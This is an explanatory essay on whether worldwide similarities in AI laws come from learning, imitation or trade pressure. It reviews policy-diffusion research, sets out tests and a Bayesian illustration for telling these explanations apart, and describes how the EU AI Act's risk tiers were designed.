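# Does worldwide convergence in AI rules reflect learning about risk or imitation?

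## What AI laws around the world share and where they differ

Governments began to write laws specifically about artificial intelligence (AI) at the start of the 2020s. The European Commission proposed a general law in 2021, and the European Union (EU) published the final text, the AI Act, in July 2024. Peru passed a law in 2023, South Korea enacted one in January 2025 and Vietnam did so in December 2025. Bills are pending in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Mexico. Many of these texts resemble one another. Political scientists call it convergence when rules in different places become more alike, whatever the cause. The cause of convergence in AI rules is an open question. Governments may have learned from evidence, copied a prominent model or given in to trade pressure.

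Three kinds of rule recur in AI laws around the world. One is labelling, a duty to disclose, visibly or in machine-readable form, that content or a conversation comes from AI. For example, if someone makes a deepfake, a synthetic video, of a politician giving a speech that never took place, a labelling rule requires the company behind the software or the person who posts the clip to mark it as artificial.

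Risk tiers are classes of AI use, with stricter duties for the classes that lawmakers judge more dangerous. The EU has four. Chee (2026), in *What are the emerging regulations to rein in AI harms?*, gives examples: a spam filter is in the lowest tier and carries no specific duties, a chatbot's operator must disclose what the chatbot is, and a hiring tool that sorts applicants' CVs is high-risk and will have to meet requirements for activity logs, accuracy and cybersecurity from late 2027. The EU bans uses in the top tier outright. Because the tier depends on the use, the same language model could fall under the lowest tier in a spam filter and the high-risk tier in a hiring tool.

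Human oversight rules require that people be able to monitor, correct or stop an AI system. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring that can deny someone a loan as a high-risk use. Under an oversight rule, a bank employee must be able to review the refused application and overturn the refusal. Mann (2026) reported in *Brazil Advances AI Consumer Protection Rules With Real Teeth* that in June 2026 Brazilian lawmakers advanced a consumer bill that would require companies to disclose their use of AI and allow human review of automated decisions.

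A forged speech, a lost job and a refused loan are less severe than catastrophic risk, which means the possibility of harm on the scale of mass deaths or lasting loss of human control over AI. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), a study by CERRE, a Brussels think tank on regulation, describes perceived AI risks as ranging from the usual risks of technological products to "existential" ones for humanity. A law can deal thoroughly with the first kind and leave the second unaddressed. The EU and South Korea have separate provisions for the most capable models, but rules on everyday harms recur most widely.

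### Who has what in late 2026

Some governments want an economy-wide law that sets the same duties for AI in every industry. Others adapt the existing rules for sectors such as banking, healthcare or employment to particular uses of AI. In *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, the Seoul law professor Sangchul Park (2026) sorted jurisdictions into these two groups in the spring of 2026. Park put the EU, South Korea, Vietnam, several Latin American countries and the US state of Colorado in the economy-wide group, and most of the jurisdictions that lead in AI development, including the US federal government, the United Kingdom and China, in the sector-by-sector group.

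Several of them have since been changed or delayed. EU lawmakers amended the AI Act in 2026 and postponed its high-risk duties, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, lists the new dates. Colorado replaced its 2024 law with a narrower one. In July, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that Brazil's Congress had put off its vote on the AI bill until after the elections. On 1 October the bill was still before the Chamber of Deputies with 37 other proposals attached, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026).

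Chile's government under Gabriel Boric backed an AI bill modelled on European rules, but under his successor, José Antonio Kast, the science ministry prepared to replace the entire text. The minister, Ximena Lincolao, considered the old bill incoherent, and the new proposal drew on the United States and Singapore for ways to encourage investment, as T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026) reported in August. Experts consulted for Corvalán's *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno* (2026) warned that it would be difficult to cut bureaucracy without leaving rights unprotected. By November a bill was advancing in the Senate with the stated aim of regulating each technology in proportion to its context and actual impact, according to CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas*. In July the Chamber of Deputies gave first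 approval, with 128 votes in favour, to a separate bill on deepfakes that sets requirements for platforms and content creators, as Cooperativa's *Diputados aprobaron en general proyecto que regula la IA* (2026) reported.

| Jurisdiction | Approach | What it has | Status as of |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Economy-wide | AI Act: first bans since February 2025, most rules since August 2026, high-risk duties from December 2027 and August 2028 | October 2026 (European Parliament) |
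| South Korea | Economy-wide | AI Basic Act (Park translates it as Framework Act), in force since 22 January 2026 | Spring 2026 (Park) |
| Vietnam | Economy-wide | AI law, in force since 1 March 2026 | Spring 2026 (Park) |
| Peru | Economy-wide | Law of July 2023; detailed regulations in force since 22 January 2026 | Spring 2026 (Park) |
| Brazil | Economy-wide | Bill 2338/2023, through the Senate and pending in the Chamber | October 2026 (Senado Notícias) |
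| Chile | Economy-wide, now looser | Bill advancing in the Senate | November 2026 (CNN Chile) |
| Colombia | Economy-wide | Bill submitted to the Senate in July 2025 | Spring 2026 (Park) |
| Mexico | Economy-wide | Several bills, and a proposal to give AI law a constitutional basis | Spring 2026 (Park) |
| Colorado | Economy-wide, now narrower | Law on "automated decision-making technology" in place of the 2024 act | September 2026 (Chee) |
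| United States (federal) | Sectoral | No comprehensive law; a White House framework favours a light national standard | September 2026 (Chee) |
| United Kingdom | Sectoral | Policy paper of 2023 in favour of context-specific rules | Spring 2026 (Park) |
| China | Sectoral | Binding rules on particular uses, including labelling since September 2025 | September 2026 (Chee) |
| Japan | Sectoral | Act of 2025 that promotes AI through guidance, not penalties | Spring 2026 (Park) |
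| India | Sectoral | Guidelines of November 2025; no separate AI law | Spring 2026 (Park) |
| Israel | Sectoral | Policy of December 2023 in favour of sectoral rules | Spring 2026 (Park) |
| Singapore | Sectoral | Voluntary frameworks and sector-specific rules | September 2026 (Chee) |
| Switzerland | Sectoral | Decision of February 2025 for targeted changes; a bill to carry out the Council of Europe's AI convention planned for the end of 2026 | Spring 2026 (Park) |

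This division is approximate. Park classifies Japan as sectoral even though it has a general AI statute, because the statute works by guidance. China has no single AI law, but its labelling duty has applied to companies since September 2025. The EU's labelling duty did not apply to some content generators already on the market until 2 December 2026. Whether a country has an "AI act" is therefore a poor guide to which of the three rules it has.

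### What researchers have measured

Two studies from 2026 measure the similarity between countries, but they compare national AI strategies rather than laws. In these documents, governments set out what they want from AI and how they plan to achieve it. Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, searched 205 countries, found that 95 had a strategy, and coded 74 strategies that were public and in English. They recorded which goals, approaches and principles were present or absent in each.

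Of the 74 strategies, 71 include support for national research and 68 include ethical use of AI. Building national capacity is a goal in 61, and becoming a leader in AI is a goal in 59. Fewer strategies include the harder commitments. Human rights are a goal in 23, and fewer than 30 focus on legislation and regulation.

These figures show that strategies are alike, but establishing convergence would require evidence that the differences between countries shrink over time. Faveri and Bhasin plot raw counts by year, but warn that these can mislead because the number of strategies is uneven, with 18 from 2019 and three from 2017. There is therefore good evidence that the strategies share a common stock of phrases, but weaker evidence of a trend.

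In the other study, *How countries write their AI futures* (LSE Business Review, May 2026), Antoine and Chalmers scored the latest strategies of 56 countries on eight themes (ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate) and used an algorithm to group them. The groups did not match the three blocs that would be expected if countries were following an American, a European or a Chinese model. France and Germany share a group with South Korea, Canada and Saudi Arabia. Italy, Sweden and Denmark are grouped with the United States, Brazil and Bangladesh. China's group includes India and Japan.

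Comparing those groups with the table of laws shows that a country's AI strategy is a poor guide to its legislation. France and Italy have strategies in different groups, but the same AI Act binds both. Brazil's strategy is in the same group as the American one, while its main AI bill follows the European risk-based pattern. South Korea and Canada share a group, but South Korea has a law in force and Canada's bill expired in January 2025.

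A government can endorse ethical AI in a strategy without deciding who must do what, or what happens to those who don't comply. Faveri and Bhasin borrow a term from research on natural-resource policy, "divergence within convergence", for governments that adopt the same high-level language and then choose different instruments. Governments also share aims but rank them differently. CERRE lists prevention of harm, fundamental rights, innovation and national security among the objectives present in every jurisdiction it examined. Where a country falls in a comparison also depends on which document is used. Antoine and Chalmers used the 2025 action plan for the United States, and they note that the White House's legislative recommendations of March 2026 would have put the country elsewhere on their map.

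### The case that the EU's law has few copies

Some observers doubt that there is much convergence to explain. Anda Bologa of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) found that Peru's laws echo the European text and that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks. Bologa cites Ugo Pagallo of the University of Turin, who thinks the AI Act is too complicated for other countries to adopt easily. It combines product-safety audits, fundamental-rights tests and voluntary codes in a single statute, and this "patchwork effect" makes it hard for foreign regulators to copy the text. Marco Almada and Anca Radu of the University of Luxembourg point to timing, since the EU legislated ahead of parallel work in the G7, the OECD and the Council of Europe. Bologa also points to the cost of the assessments that companies must complete before launching a product.

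The count is out of date. Canada's bill is no longer pending, and Vietnam, which Bologa does not mention, has a law in force. Park describes South Korea's act as modelled on the EU's but less stringent, while Bologa treats it as a light, pro-growth alternative. Both descriptions hold up, because laws can be similar in their vocabulary, in the legal duties they create or in how officials enforce them, and South Korea's act resembles the EU's to a different degree in each respect.

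Korea's AI act uses much of the same vocabulary as the EU's, including risk and transparency, though Park traces its term "high-impact AI" to the Canadian bill. The duties in the two laws overlap only in part. According to Bologa, Korean developers of high-impact systems file a risk review with the science ministry but need no outside audit, and the act has none of the EU's outright bans. The laws also differ widely in enforcement. Korean fines are capped at 30 million won (about €21,000), while EU fines can reach 7% of worldwide turnover, which is €700 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion.

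Enforcement is the weakest part of AI laws elsewhere too. GIGA, a Hamburg research institute, finds that many of the AI rules being drafted in Latin America appear to lack precision and enforcement mechanisms. The EU's own high-risk duties do not yet apply, so a country that copied its high-risk tier in 2026 was copying duties that no European regulator had enforced. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the 2026 amendments "more cosmetic than real" and a way for Brussels to buy time.

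The sceptics are therefore right about enforcement and whole statutes. *How National Narratives Drive AI Policy* (2026) goes further and argues that American, Chinese and European frameworks are moving apart. That is compatible with wide agreement on vocabulary, and with very different systems imposing some of the same duties, especially labelling.

### Convergence and diffusion

Similar AI rules do not prove that one government influenced another. Maggetti and Gilardi (2016), in *Problems (and solutions) in the measurement of policy diffusion mechanisms*, distinguish convergence from policy diffusion, in which some governments' choices influence the choices of others. They compare convergence without diffusion to people opening umbrellas when it starts to rain, all doing the same thing without copying each other. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 is an obvious candidate for a common cause of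 this kind, and Arab News' *Brave new world* (2026) dates governments' struggle with generative AI from that moment. However, the European Commission had published its proposal for AI rules the year before.

Diffusion can also happen without convergence. Gilardi (2016) points out that convergence is an outcome, whereas diffusion is a process, and that researchers can also study the abandonment of a policy as diffusion. Chile's government was looking at foreign examples when it turned away from the European approach, which would make its AI law less like the EU's.

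Five explanations compete for the similarities in AI rules:

- Learning about results: a government adopts, changes or rejects a rule because of how it worked elsewhere.
- Learning about risk: new evidence of a danger, such as an incident, a test or a study, prompts the rule.
- Imitation: a government copies a rule because of who has it, not because of what it achieves. Maggetti and Gilardi call this emulation.
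- Trade leverage: a government adopts or drops a rule to keep market access, satisfy a trade condition or avoid a penalty.
- Common pressure: governments react separately to the same event or problem, as with the umbrellas.

Scholars disagree about what counts as diffusion. Maggetti and Gilardi exclude coercion by powerful states because diffusion, in their view, has no central actor coordinating the spread. That definition would leave out a possible influence on AI rules, since the US government has openly pushed back against the EU's law.

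The same facts can also fit several explanations. Faveri and Bhasin found that national strategies in Africa follow the African Union's strategy more closely than national strategies in the other two regions they studied follow their own regional strategies. They suggest that African governments with little AI expertise used the regional text as a blueprint, and they describe this as drawing lessons. It could as easily be imitation, unless those governments looked at how the blueprint had worked. Telling the two apart requires knowing when each government acted, what its lawmakers cited and copied, what trade ties it had, and what it did when the blueprint changed.

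## How to tell learning from imitation and trade pressure

*The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (Shipan and Volden, 2008) is one of the clearest attempts to separate learning from imitation. It tracks when the 675 largest US cities adopted three kinds of anti-smoking rule between 1975 and 2000: restrictions on smoking in government buildings, restrictions on smoking in restaurants, and limits on young people's access to cigarettes.

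They illustrate the difference between learning and imitation with examples from childhood. A child who avoids a hot burner after seeing someone get burned has learned, while a child who jumps off the garage roof because an older brother did is imitating. Similarly, a city council learns if it copies a restaurant ban after finding that restaurants elsewhere kept their customers, but imitates if it copies the ban to look like the big city down the road.

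### Measuring four mechanisms in 675 cities

A council's motives do not appear in a dataset, so Shipan and Volden chose a stand-in for each mechanism:

- Learning: the share of the state's population living in cities that already had the rule.
- Economic competition: the combined population of cities within ten miles that lacked the rule, divided by the city's own population. If neither has a ban, a small town beside a city five times its size scores 5 and the city scores 0.2, because the town has more customers to lose.
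- Imitation: whether the nearest larger city in the same state already had the rule.
- Coercion: whether the state had a law of its own, and whether that law barred cities from acting.

They then ran an event-history analysis, which estimates the chance that a city adopts a rule in a given year if it has not already done so. Each city counts once a year for each rule until it adopts that rule. The model holds constant twelve features of the city and state, including income, education and the share of adults who smoke. The table shows the estimates with all four mechanisms in one model. The percentages convert the coefficients into changes in the odds of adoption in a given year.

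| Measure | Coefficient | Change in odds | Coefficient with a two-year lag | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning: ten more percentage points of the state's population covered | 3.20 | +38% | 2.47 | +28% |
| Competition: one standard deviation more exposed to neighbours without the rule | −0.032 | −26% | −0.025 | −21% |
| Imitation: nearest bigger city has the rule | 0.456 | +58% | 0.243 | +28% |
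| Coercion: state has its own law | −0.345 | −29% | −0.422 | −34% |
| Coercion: state bars local rules | −2.75 | −94% | −2.74 | −94% |

Imitation looks much stronger when it is the only factor in the model. In that model, a city was three times as likely to adopt the rule if a bigger neighbour had it. Adding the other mechanisms cut the coefficient for imitation to less than half its size, mainly because of the learning measure. Much of the apparent imitation of one large neighbour was therefore part of a wider spread across the state.

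The lagged estimates show that imitation is short-lived. When Shipan and Volden replaced each measure with its value two years earlier, the imitation coefficient fell by nearly half and became hard to distinguish from zero, while the coefficients for learning and competition fell by less than a quarter. This fits the definitions of imitation and learning, since a council that wants to resemble a leader has no reason to wait, but evidence about a policy's effects takes time to gather and stays useful for years.

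Smaller cities were also more prone to imitation. A bigger neighbour's rule raised the odds of adoption by 59% in a city of 50,000 people and by 34% in a city of 500,000, and the effect disappeared at about 1.2 million. Learning was stronger in larger cities, which have bigger and more professional governments. If countries behave like cities, governments with few AI specialists should be the most likely to imitate, but the smoking data cannot establish that.

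Shipan and Volden stress that nobody can learn from a policy that no one has tried. Their learning measure, the share of people living under earlier bans, therefore captures only the opportunity to learn. It doesn't show whether the bans worked or whether any council checked, a weakness that matters a great deal for AI. Shipan and Volden justify the measure by noting that cities rarely repealed smoking rules and that public-health studies had found such rules could reduce smoking without hurting restaurants. A council that looked at experience elsewhere would therefore have found encouraging results. They concede that without that evidence, it would be harder to say what cities had learned.

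AI rules lack both supports, since Colorado has retreated from its first law and the EU has postponed its high-risk duties, which are still unenforced. The growing number of countries with risk tiers therefore doesn't show that governments are learning about results. The number could just as easily be growing because each new law makes the next government more anxious to have one.

### What a valid measure needs

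Researchers have used the number of earlier adopters to measure different mechanisms. Maggetti and Gilardi reviewed 114 articles on policy diffusion from 1990 to 2012 and recorded how each mechanism was measured. The articles used the number of earlier adopters to measure learning four times, imitation seven times and competition once. They used similarity of position within a network, such as two countries trading with the same partners, to measure learning six times, imitation twelve times and competition thirteen times. Two researchers could therefore find the same pattern in the same data and report different causes.

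Maggetti and Gilardi work out what each measure would have to contain:

- A measure of learning needs information about success or failure elsewhere. Of the 47 indicators of learning in their count, only 18 recorded whether a policy had succeeded.
- A measure of imitation has to show how other governments' choices change what counts as appropriate. One sign is a shift in the burden of proof. When an idea is new, its advocates have to justify it, but once it is widely accepted its opponents have to explain why their country should be different.
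- A measure of competition must identify actual competitors and what they have done.

Trade leverage is a form of coercion, so it needs its own standard. Blatter, Portmann and Rausis (2021), in *Theorizing policy diffusion*, discuss the standard example, in which the EU makes membership or access to its market conditional on a country adopting EU policies. A valid measure of leverage would therefore identify the condition, the party able to impose it and what the country stood to lose. Trade volume is not enough, because countries that trade heavily also tend to exchange officials, experts and ideas. Economic motives don't always involve leverage either. A government that loosens its AI rules to attract investment is competing with other countries rather than yielding to pressure from one of them.

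Even careful definitions of learning and imitation overlap somewhat. Blatter and colleagues point out that "learning" can mean that an official revises a belief in response to new data, or that a community of experts comes to agree on what counts as knowledge. A ministry that adopts risk tiers because every specialist it consults considers them sound could fit the second meaning without having seen any results.

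### Influence and common causes look alike

Even with better indicators, it is hard to tell whether countries adopt similar laws because they influence one another or because they face similar circumstances. This is known as Galton's problem. *Taking 'Galton's Problem' Seriously* (Braun and Gilardi, 2006) calls a wave of laws without influence "spurious diffusion", as when people all open their umbrellas because it starts to rain. One of its examples is the worldwide spread of an American style of law, which Kelemen and Sibbitt had traced to economic liberalisation and political fragmentation within each country.

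The same doubt applies to much of the older research. *A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion* (2008) compares governments that learn only from their own experience with governments that also learn from one another. Both produce such similar patterns that independent decisions could explain much of the accepted evidence for diffusion.

A very large dataset does not settle the matter either. In *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States* (*Review of Economic Studies*), DellaVigna and Kim (2025) analysed 602 state laws from the 1950s to the 2010s. For each state that had not yet adopted a law, they checked whether the earlier adopters were concentrated among the states most like it. One measure of likeness was geography. Suppose 16 states have a law. If five of them are among the 15 states nearest to a state without it, which is about what chance would produce, that state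 scores close to 0. If ten of them are, it scores close to the maximum of 1.

Until the 1990s, geography was the best predictor of which states would adopt a policy next, but by the 2010s the best predictor was party control. For states where one party held the governorship and both legislative chambers, adoption by other states under the same party had a coefficient of 0.64, compared with 0.42 for adoption by nearby states. DellaVigna and Kim do not interpret these estimates as causal. Neighbouring states may learn from each other, compete for business, share the same preferences or face the same lobbyist, and these explanations make several of the same predictions.

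Party control is a rival explanation that the smoking study did not test. After 1990, when a state moved from divided government to control by a single party, its chance of adopting a law that suited that party rose by about two percentage points relative to laws that suited the other side. Laws with no partisan leaning showed no increase. In AI policy, too, the effect of an election can be mistaken for learning. The change of government in Chile, for example, might be enough to explain its turn away from the European approach.

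Braun and Gilardi also show why different motives can end in the same law. In their model a government compares its current policy with an alternative. Let *m* be how effective it believes the current policy to be and *n* how effective it believes the alternative to be, each between 0 and 1. Let *U* be the political payoff of the current policy and *V* that of the alternative. *C* is the cost of switching and *p* the chance that the reform passes. The government tries to switch if

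*nV* − *mU* > *C*/*p*

Learning changes *m* and *n*, the beliefs about what works. Coercion changes the payoffs *U* and *V*, and so does symbolic imitation, which means copying a policy because conformity is rewarding.

In an invented example, both payoffs are 10, *m* is 0.6, *n* is 0.5, *C* is 1 and *p* is 0.5. The left side is 5 − 6 = −1 and the threshold is 2, so the government keeps its policy. If good results abroad raise *n* to 0.9, the left side becomes 9 − 6 = 3 and the government switches. If a trading partner's demand instead raises *V* to 18 while *n* stays at 0.5, the left side is again 3 and the government also switches. The resulting laws would be identical, so only evidence about what officials believed, and what they stood to gain or lose, could tell the two cases apart.

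In the model, a government can also learn that a foreign law works better than its own and still reject it because voters or a powerful industry would object. A refusal therefore doesn't prove that the government failed to study the evidence.

### Why a dozen AI laws are too few for statistics

An event-history model of AI laws could take this form:

log[*h*/(1 − *h*)] = *a* + *b*₁ × Incidents + *b*₂ × Results + *b*₃ × Leader + *b*₄ × Trade

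Here *h* is the chance that a country without an AI law adopts one this year, and *a* sets the baseline. *Incidents* is the number of serious AI failures in that country in the previous year. *Results* is a score for how well AI laws have worked elsewhere. *Leader* is 0 until a prominent government, such as the EU, has an AI law, and 1 afterwards. *Trade* is the share of the country's trade that goes to places with an AI law. For example, if 40% goes to the EU and 5% to South Korea, *Trade* is 0.45 once both have legislated.

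The four coefficients would then measure learning about risk, learning about results, imitation and trade leverage, in that order. If a country has a 3% chance of adopting a law this year and *b*₃ is 0.456, the value for American cities, the chance rises to about 4.7% once the leader has acted. The model would also need a separate term for each year to absorb common pressure from any shock that hit every country at once.

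There are far too few laws to estimate this. A widely used rule of thumb is to have at least ten events, here adoptions, for every variable. *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* specifies that the rule should apply to every parameter the model estimates, and there can be more parameters than named variables. A model with four coefficients would therefore need 40 adoptions, and more if it included terms for individual years. A dozen laws provide three adoptions per coefficient, and by this rule could support a model with just one variable. By comparison, Shipan and Volden had roughly 500 adoptions.

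The rule of ten events per variable is rough. Van Smeden, de Groot and colleagues (2016), in *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion*, note that only one of three earlier simulation studies supported a minimum of ten, and they found that other factors, including total sample size, also matter. Still, a dozen laws would be too few for the full model under any plausible adjustment to the rule. Comparative work on AI regulation uses similarly small samples. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) lists thirteen jurisdictions and compares eight, with a warning that the eight do not represent governments in general.

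Three problems would remain even after more laws are passed. The Results variable is almost empty because few AI rules have been in force long enough for anyone to evaluate them. The Leader variable switches from 0 to 1 in the same year for every country, so its effect can't be separated from the effects of other worldwide events that year. The EU is both the most prominent example to imitate and a very large market, so the countries most exposed to its trade may also be those most inclined to admire its laws.

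### Five tests for a small number of cases

With few cases, researchers can look closely at how each decision came about. Starke (2013), in *Qualitative methods for the study of policy diffusion*, recommends combining two methods. The first compares cases that differ widely, including governments that refused the policy. The second, process tracing, reconstructs a decision step by step from documents and interviews. Five tests apply these methods to AI rules.

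**Timing** matters because a government can learn from results only if they were available when it acted. Timing can also weaken a claim of outside pressure. Starke describes Kurt Weyland's research on Latin American countries that considered Chile's privatised pension system. In most of them, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund supported reform only after it was under way, so their pressure could not have started it.

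One test is which **sources** lawmakers cited. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (2026) uses citations in American states' guidance to schools to examine whether states learn from one another or rely on the same outside sources. A reference to the EU's AI Act shows that officials knew of it, but a reference to an evaluation of the Act's effects would be evidence that they had learned about its results. A lack of foreign citations proves little, because politicians sometimes hide a policy's foreign origins to keep the credit for themselves.

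The **text** of a law can show what lawmakers copied and what they adapted. The best evidence of copying is a copied mistake, and Starke cites a case in which officials reproduced the drafting errors in another jurisdiction's legislation. General resemblance is much weaker evidence, as shown by a study of the public registers in which governments list the AI systems they use. In *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, Das and Guha (2026) checked each register for 23 fields, such as a system's purpose, legal basis and risks. They scored every pair of registers by dividing the number of fields the two shared by the number that appeared in at least one of them.

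Pairs of registers launched within two years of each other had an average similarity of 0.540, against 0.504 for pairs launched further apart. To see whether chance could explain the gap, Das and Guha repeatedly shuffled the launch dates among the registers. A gap at least that large appeared in about 18% of the shuffles, so they found no evidence that registers launched close together were more alike. The most similar pair was Chile's and Colombia's, which might suggest regional borrowing, but the next was Mexico's and a European database. They conclude that similarity alone cannot establish borrowing and would want evidence of contact, such as a shared template, technical assistance, membership of the same professional network or a record of the designers' decisions. The same standard suits AI laws, because there is a limited number of ways to describe a high-risk system.

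The **exposure** test is whether trade ties or conditions predicted the choice. If leverage drives adoption, governments that depend heavily on a market should follow its rules more often than those that do not, and they should adopt the provisions that affect access. The test is hardest to apply to the Brussels effect, the spread of EU rules beyond the EU, because companies may carry those rules abroad without any government demanding it.

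**Reversal** is a test of what a government did after the model it followed, or the pressure on it, changed. The EU's 2026 amendments make this test possible because they introduced a delay. A government that copied the EU for its prestige might copy the delay too, while one that acted on evidence of a danger would have no reason to change course unless the evidence changed. Researchers first have to rule out a change of party in power as the cause.

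The table sets out what each explanation predicts.

| Test | Learning about results | Learning about risk | Imitation | Trade leverage | Common pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | After results elsewhere | After an incident, test or study | Soon after a prominent government acts, with or without results | After a demand, a negotiation or a deadline for market access | Soon after a shared event, with no leader |
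| Source | Evaluations, enforcement records, compliance costs | Evidence of the danger | The model's prestige, or "international standards" | Exporters' needs, trade terms, possible penalties | The shared event and domestic problems |
| Text | Keeps what worked and changes what failed | Duties aimed at the documented danger | Copied categories and wording, even where they fit badly | Close match on whatever the partner requires | Similar aims in different words |
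| Exposure | Contact with places that have results | Exposure to the danger | Ties of language, status or membership | Dependence on the partner's market | Exposure to the shared problem |
| Reversal | Changes when results change | Changes when evidence of the danger changes | Follows the model, or keeps the rule for show | Weakens when the demand ends or a stronger one replaces it | Unaffected by other governments' changes |

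None of these tests is decisive alone. A government that has studied a law and found that it works may copy it word for word, which would look like imitation in the text test. Process tracing can show that Australia looked to Britain when it reformed its public sector, but according to two sociologists quoted by Starke, it may not reveal whether the reason was colonial history, economic ties or competition.

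### Combining the evidence: an illustration

Bayes' rule can combine several imperfect clues. It starts with a probability for each explanation, multiplies each one by its likelihood (how probable the evidence would be if that explanation were true) and rescales the products to add up to 100%.

Suppose a country adopts risk tiers before any such law has produced results. The government could be learning from results elsewhere, imitating other countries, or responding to trade pressure. In this example, all the figures are illustrative, and each explanation starts with a probability of one third. A government that wants to learn from results is unlikely to act before they exist, so the likelihood of adopting this early is 0.1 under that explanation. The likelihood is 0.9 under each of the other two, because early adoption is quite normal for a government that is imitating or responding to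 trade pressure.

| Explanation | Starting probability | Likelihood | Product | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning about results | 1/3 | 0.1 | 0.033 | 5% |
| Imitation | 1/3 | 0.9 | 0.300 | 47% |
| Trade leverage | 1/3 | 0.9 | 0.300 | 47% |

Timing almost rules out learning about results in this example, but it does not distinguish imitation from leverage, which remain equally likely. The example leaves out learning about risk. Timing would not count against that explanation, because a government can respond to a danger before anyone has tested a remedy.

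Imitation and leverage are still equally likely, so another test is needed to separate them. Suppose researchers find no trade condition and little trade with the country that supplied the model. If the probability of that finding is 0.8 under learning or imitation and 0.2 under leverage, the probabilities of the explanations become 8% for learning about results, 73% for imitation and 18% for leverage. This calculation assumes that this clue and the earlier one are independent under each explanation. Counting the same fact twice, for instance once as a citation and again as copied text, would make the conclusion look firmer than it is.

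The likelihood of 0.1 for learning is also questionable, because officials can learn from more than enforcement. Maggetti and Gilardi distinguish three kinds of success: whether a policy achieves its goals, how hard it is to implement and whether it has political support. Officials can begin to judge the last two from drafts, parliamentary debates, companies' objections and public reaction. For the EU's AI Act, such material existed from the Commission's proposal onwards, three years before the final text. If a government had followed this material closely, a likelihood of 0.5 might be fairer, and the first calculation would give learning 22% and the other two explanations 39% each.

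## The European Union's risk tiers and the evidence behind them

If other governments copied an existing model, it was most likely the EU's AI Act. Whether they could have learned from the Act depends on the evidence the EU had when it designed the risk tiers, and on which of its duties had taken effect when other legislatures acted.

### How the Act sorts uses of AI

The top tier consists of nine banned practices. The European Commission's list includes social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and untargeted scraping of faces from the internet to build recognition databases.

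An AI system can enter the high-risk tier by two routes. The first covers AI in products already subject to EU safety law. If a surgical robot needs an outside safety assessment before sale, AI that serves as one of its safety components is high-risk. The second is Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The political scientist Crum (2025) points out in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* that the Act treats these areas as a proxy for risk. A program that screens job applicants is high-risk because employers use it for hiring, whether or not anyone has measured the harm it does.

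The two lower tiers are the transparency-only tier, for systems such as chatbots, and the minimal-risk tier, for everything else. By Crum's count, 44 of the Act's 113 articles cover high-risk systems and only one covers banned practices. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have a separate chapter because they have no single use to classify them by.

### A hiring tool under the high-risk rules

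Suppose a software company sells a program that ranks job applicants by their CVs, and a supermarket chain buys it. The Act calls the software company the provider and the supermarket the deployer. Some programs in the Annex III areas escape the high-risk tier because they pose no significant risk, such as one that only converts CVs to a common format. That exemption never covers profiling of individuals, so the ranking program is high-risk. The main duties are as follows:

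1. The provider looks for risks and reduces them, and repeats this for as long as the program is on the market. It might find, for example, that the program marks down applicants with gaps in their employment, which would penalise women who took maternity leave.
2. It checks its training and test data for bias. It may use sensitive data for this, such as applicants' ethnicity, if anonymous or synthetic data would not be enough.
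3. It writes technical documentation and instructions, and designs the program to keep logs, allow human oversight, and be suitably accurate and secure.
4. It assesses its own compliance, with no outside auditor, and registers the program in an EU database.
5. The supermarket assigns competent staff to oversee the program, keeps the logs for at least six months, and tells its workers and job applicants that it uses the program.
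6. The provider monitors the program after sale and reports serious incidents. National authorities can investigate and demand corrections. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, which is €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion.

None of these duties sets a maximum error rate or a limit on how far the program's selection rates may differ between men and women. The provider decides what is acceptable and must be able to justify the decision.

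### Where the tiers came from

Much of this procedure comes from EU product-safety law, as the European Commission acknowledged in the *Impact Assessment* (2021) that accompanied its proposal for the Act. Under the New Legislative Framework, the EU's template for regulating many kinds of goods, the law states requirements in general terms and standards bodies work out the technical details. If a manufacturer follows those standards, its product is legally presumed to comply. The Commission applied this template to AI and took its definition of an AI system from the OECD.

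Two earlier schemes graded algorithms by risk. In 2019 Germany's Data Ethics Commission, which advised the federal government, proposed five levels, ranging from no special rules to a ban. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which covers federal agencies, has four levels of impact, with stricter duties at the higher ones. The resemblance to the EU's tiers makes borrowing plausible but does not prove it. The European Commission knew of the Canadian directive, because it describes the directive's requirements in its impact assessment. The assessment does not describe how those requirements had worked, and by the Commission's account the directive had taken effect only in April 2020.

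The high-risk list has a better-documented source inside the EU. In October 2020 the European Parliament proposed its own list of high-risk uses, including recruitment, student grading and lending, and the European Commission acknowledged that its list largely overlapped with Parliament's. Commission staff started from 132 examples of AI use in a draft international standards report, added others, and screened them against ten criteria, such as whether a system had already caused harm, whether people could opt out and whether the outcome was reversible. They left out brokering and taxation, partly because they had too little evidence that AI had caused harm there.

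The EU therefore drew mainly on its own earlier law and its Parliament, so its approach reflects neither imitation of another government nor, so far, learning about results.

### What the Commission knew in 2021

The Commission's evidence of harm was real but patchy. A Dutch court had ruled that SyRI, a government system for detecting welfare fraud, was opaque and interfered unduly with private life. A British appeal court had found a police force's use of facial recognition unlawful. Researchers had shown that facial analysis software recognised gender well for white men but not for black women. The impact assessment also cites a finding that job-advertising algorithms generally favoured men for high-paying jobs. Much of the discussion of physical safety describes what could go wrong, such as a self-driving car reading a stop sign as a speed sign because of stickers on it.

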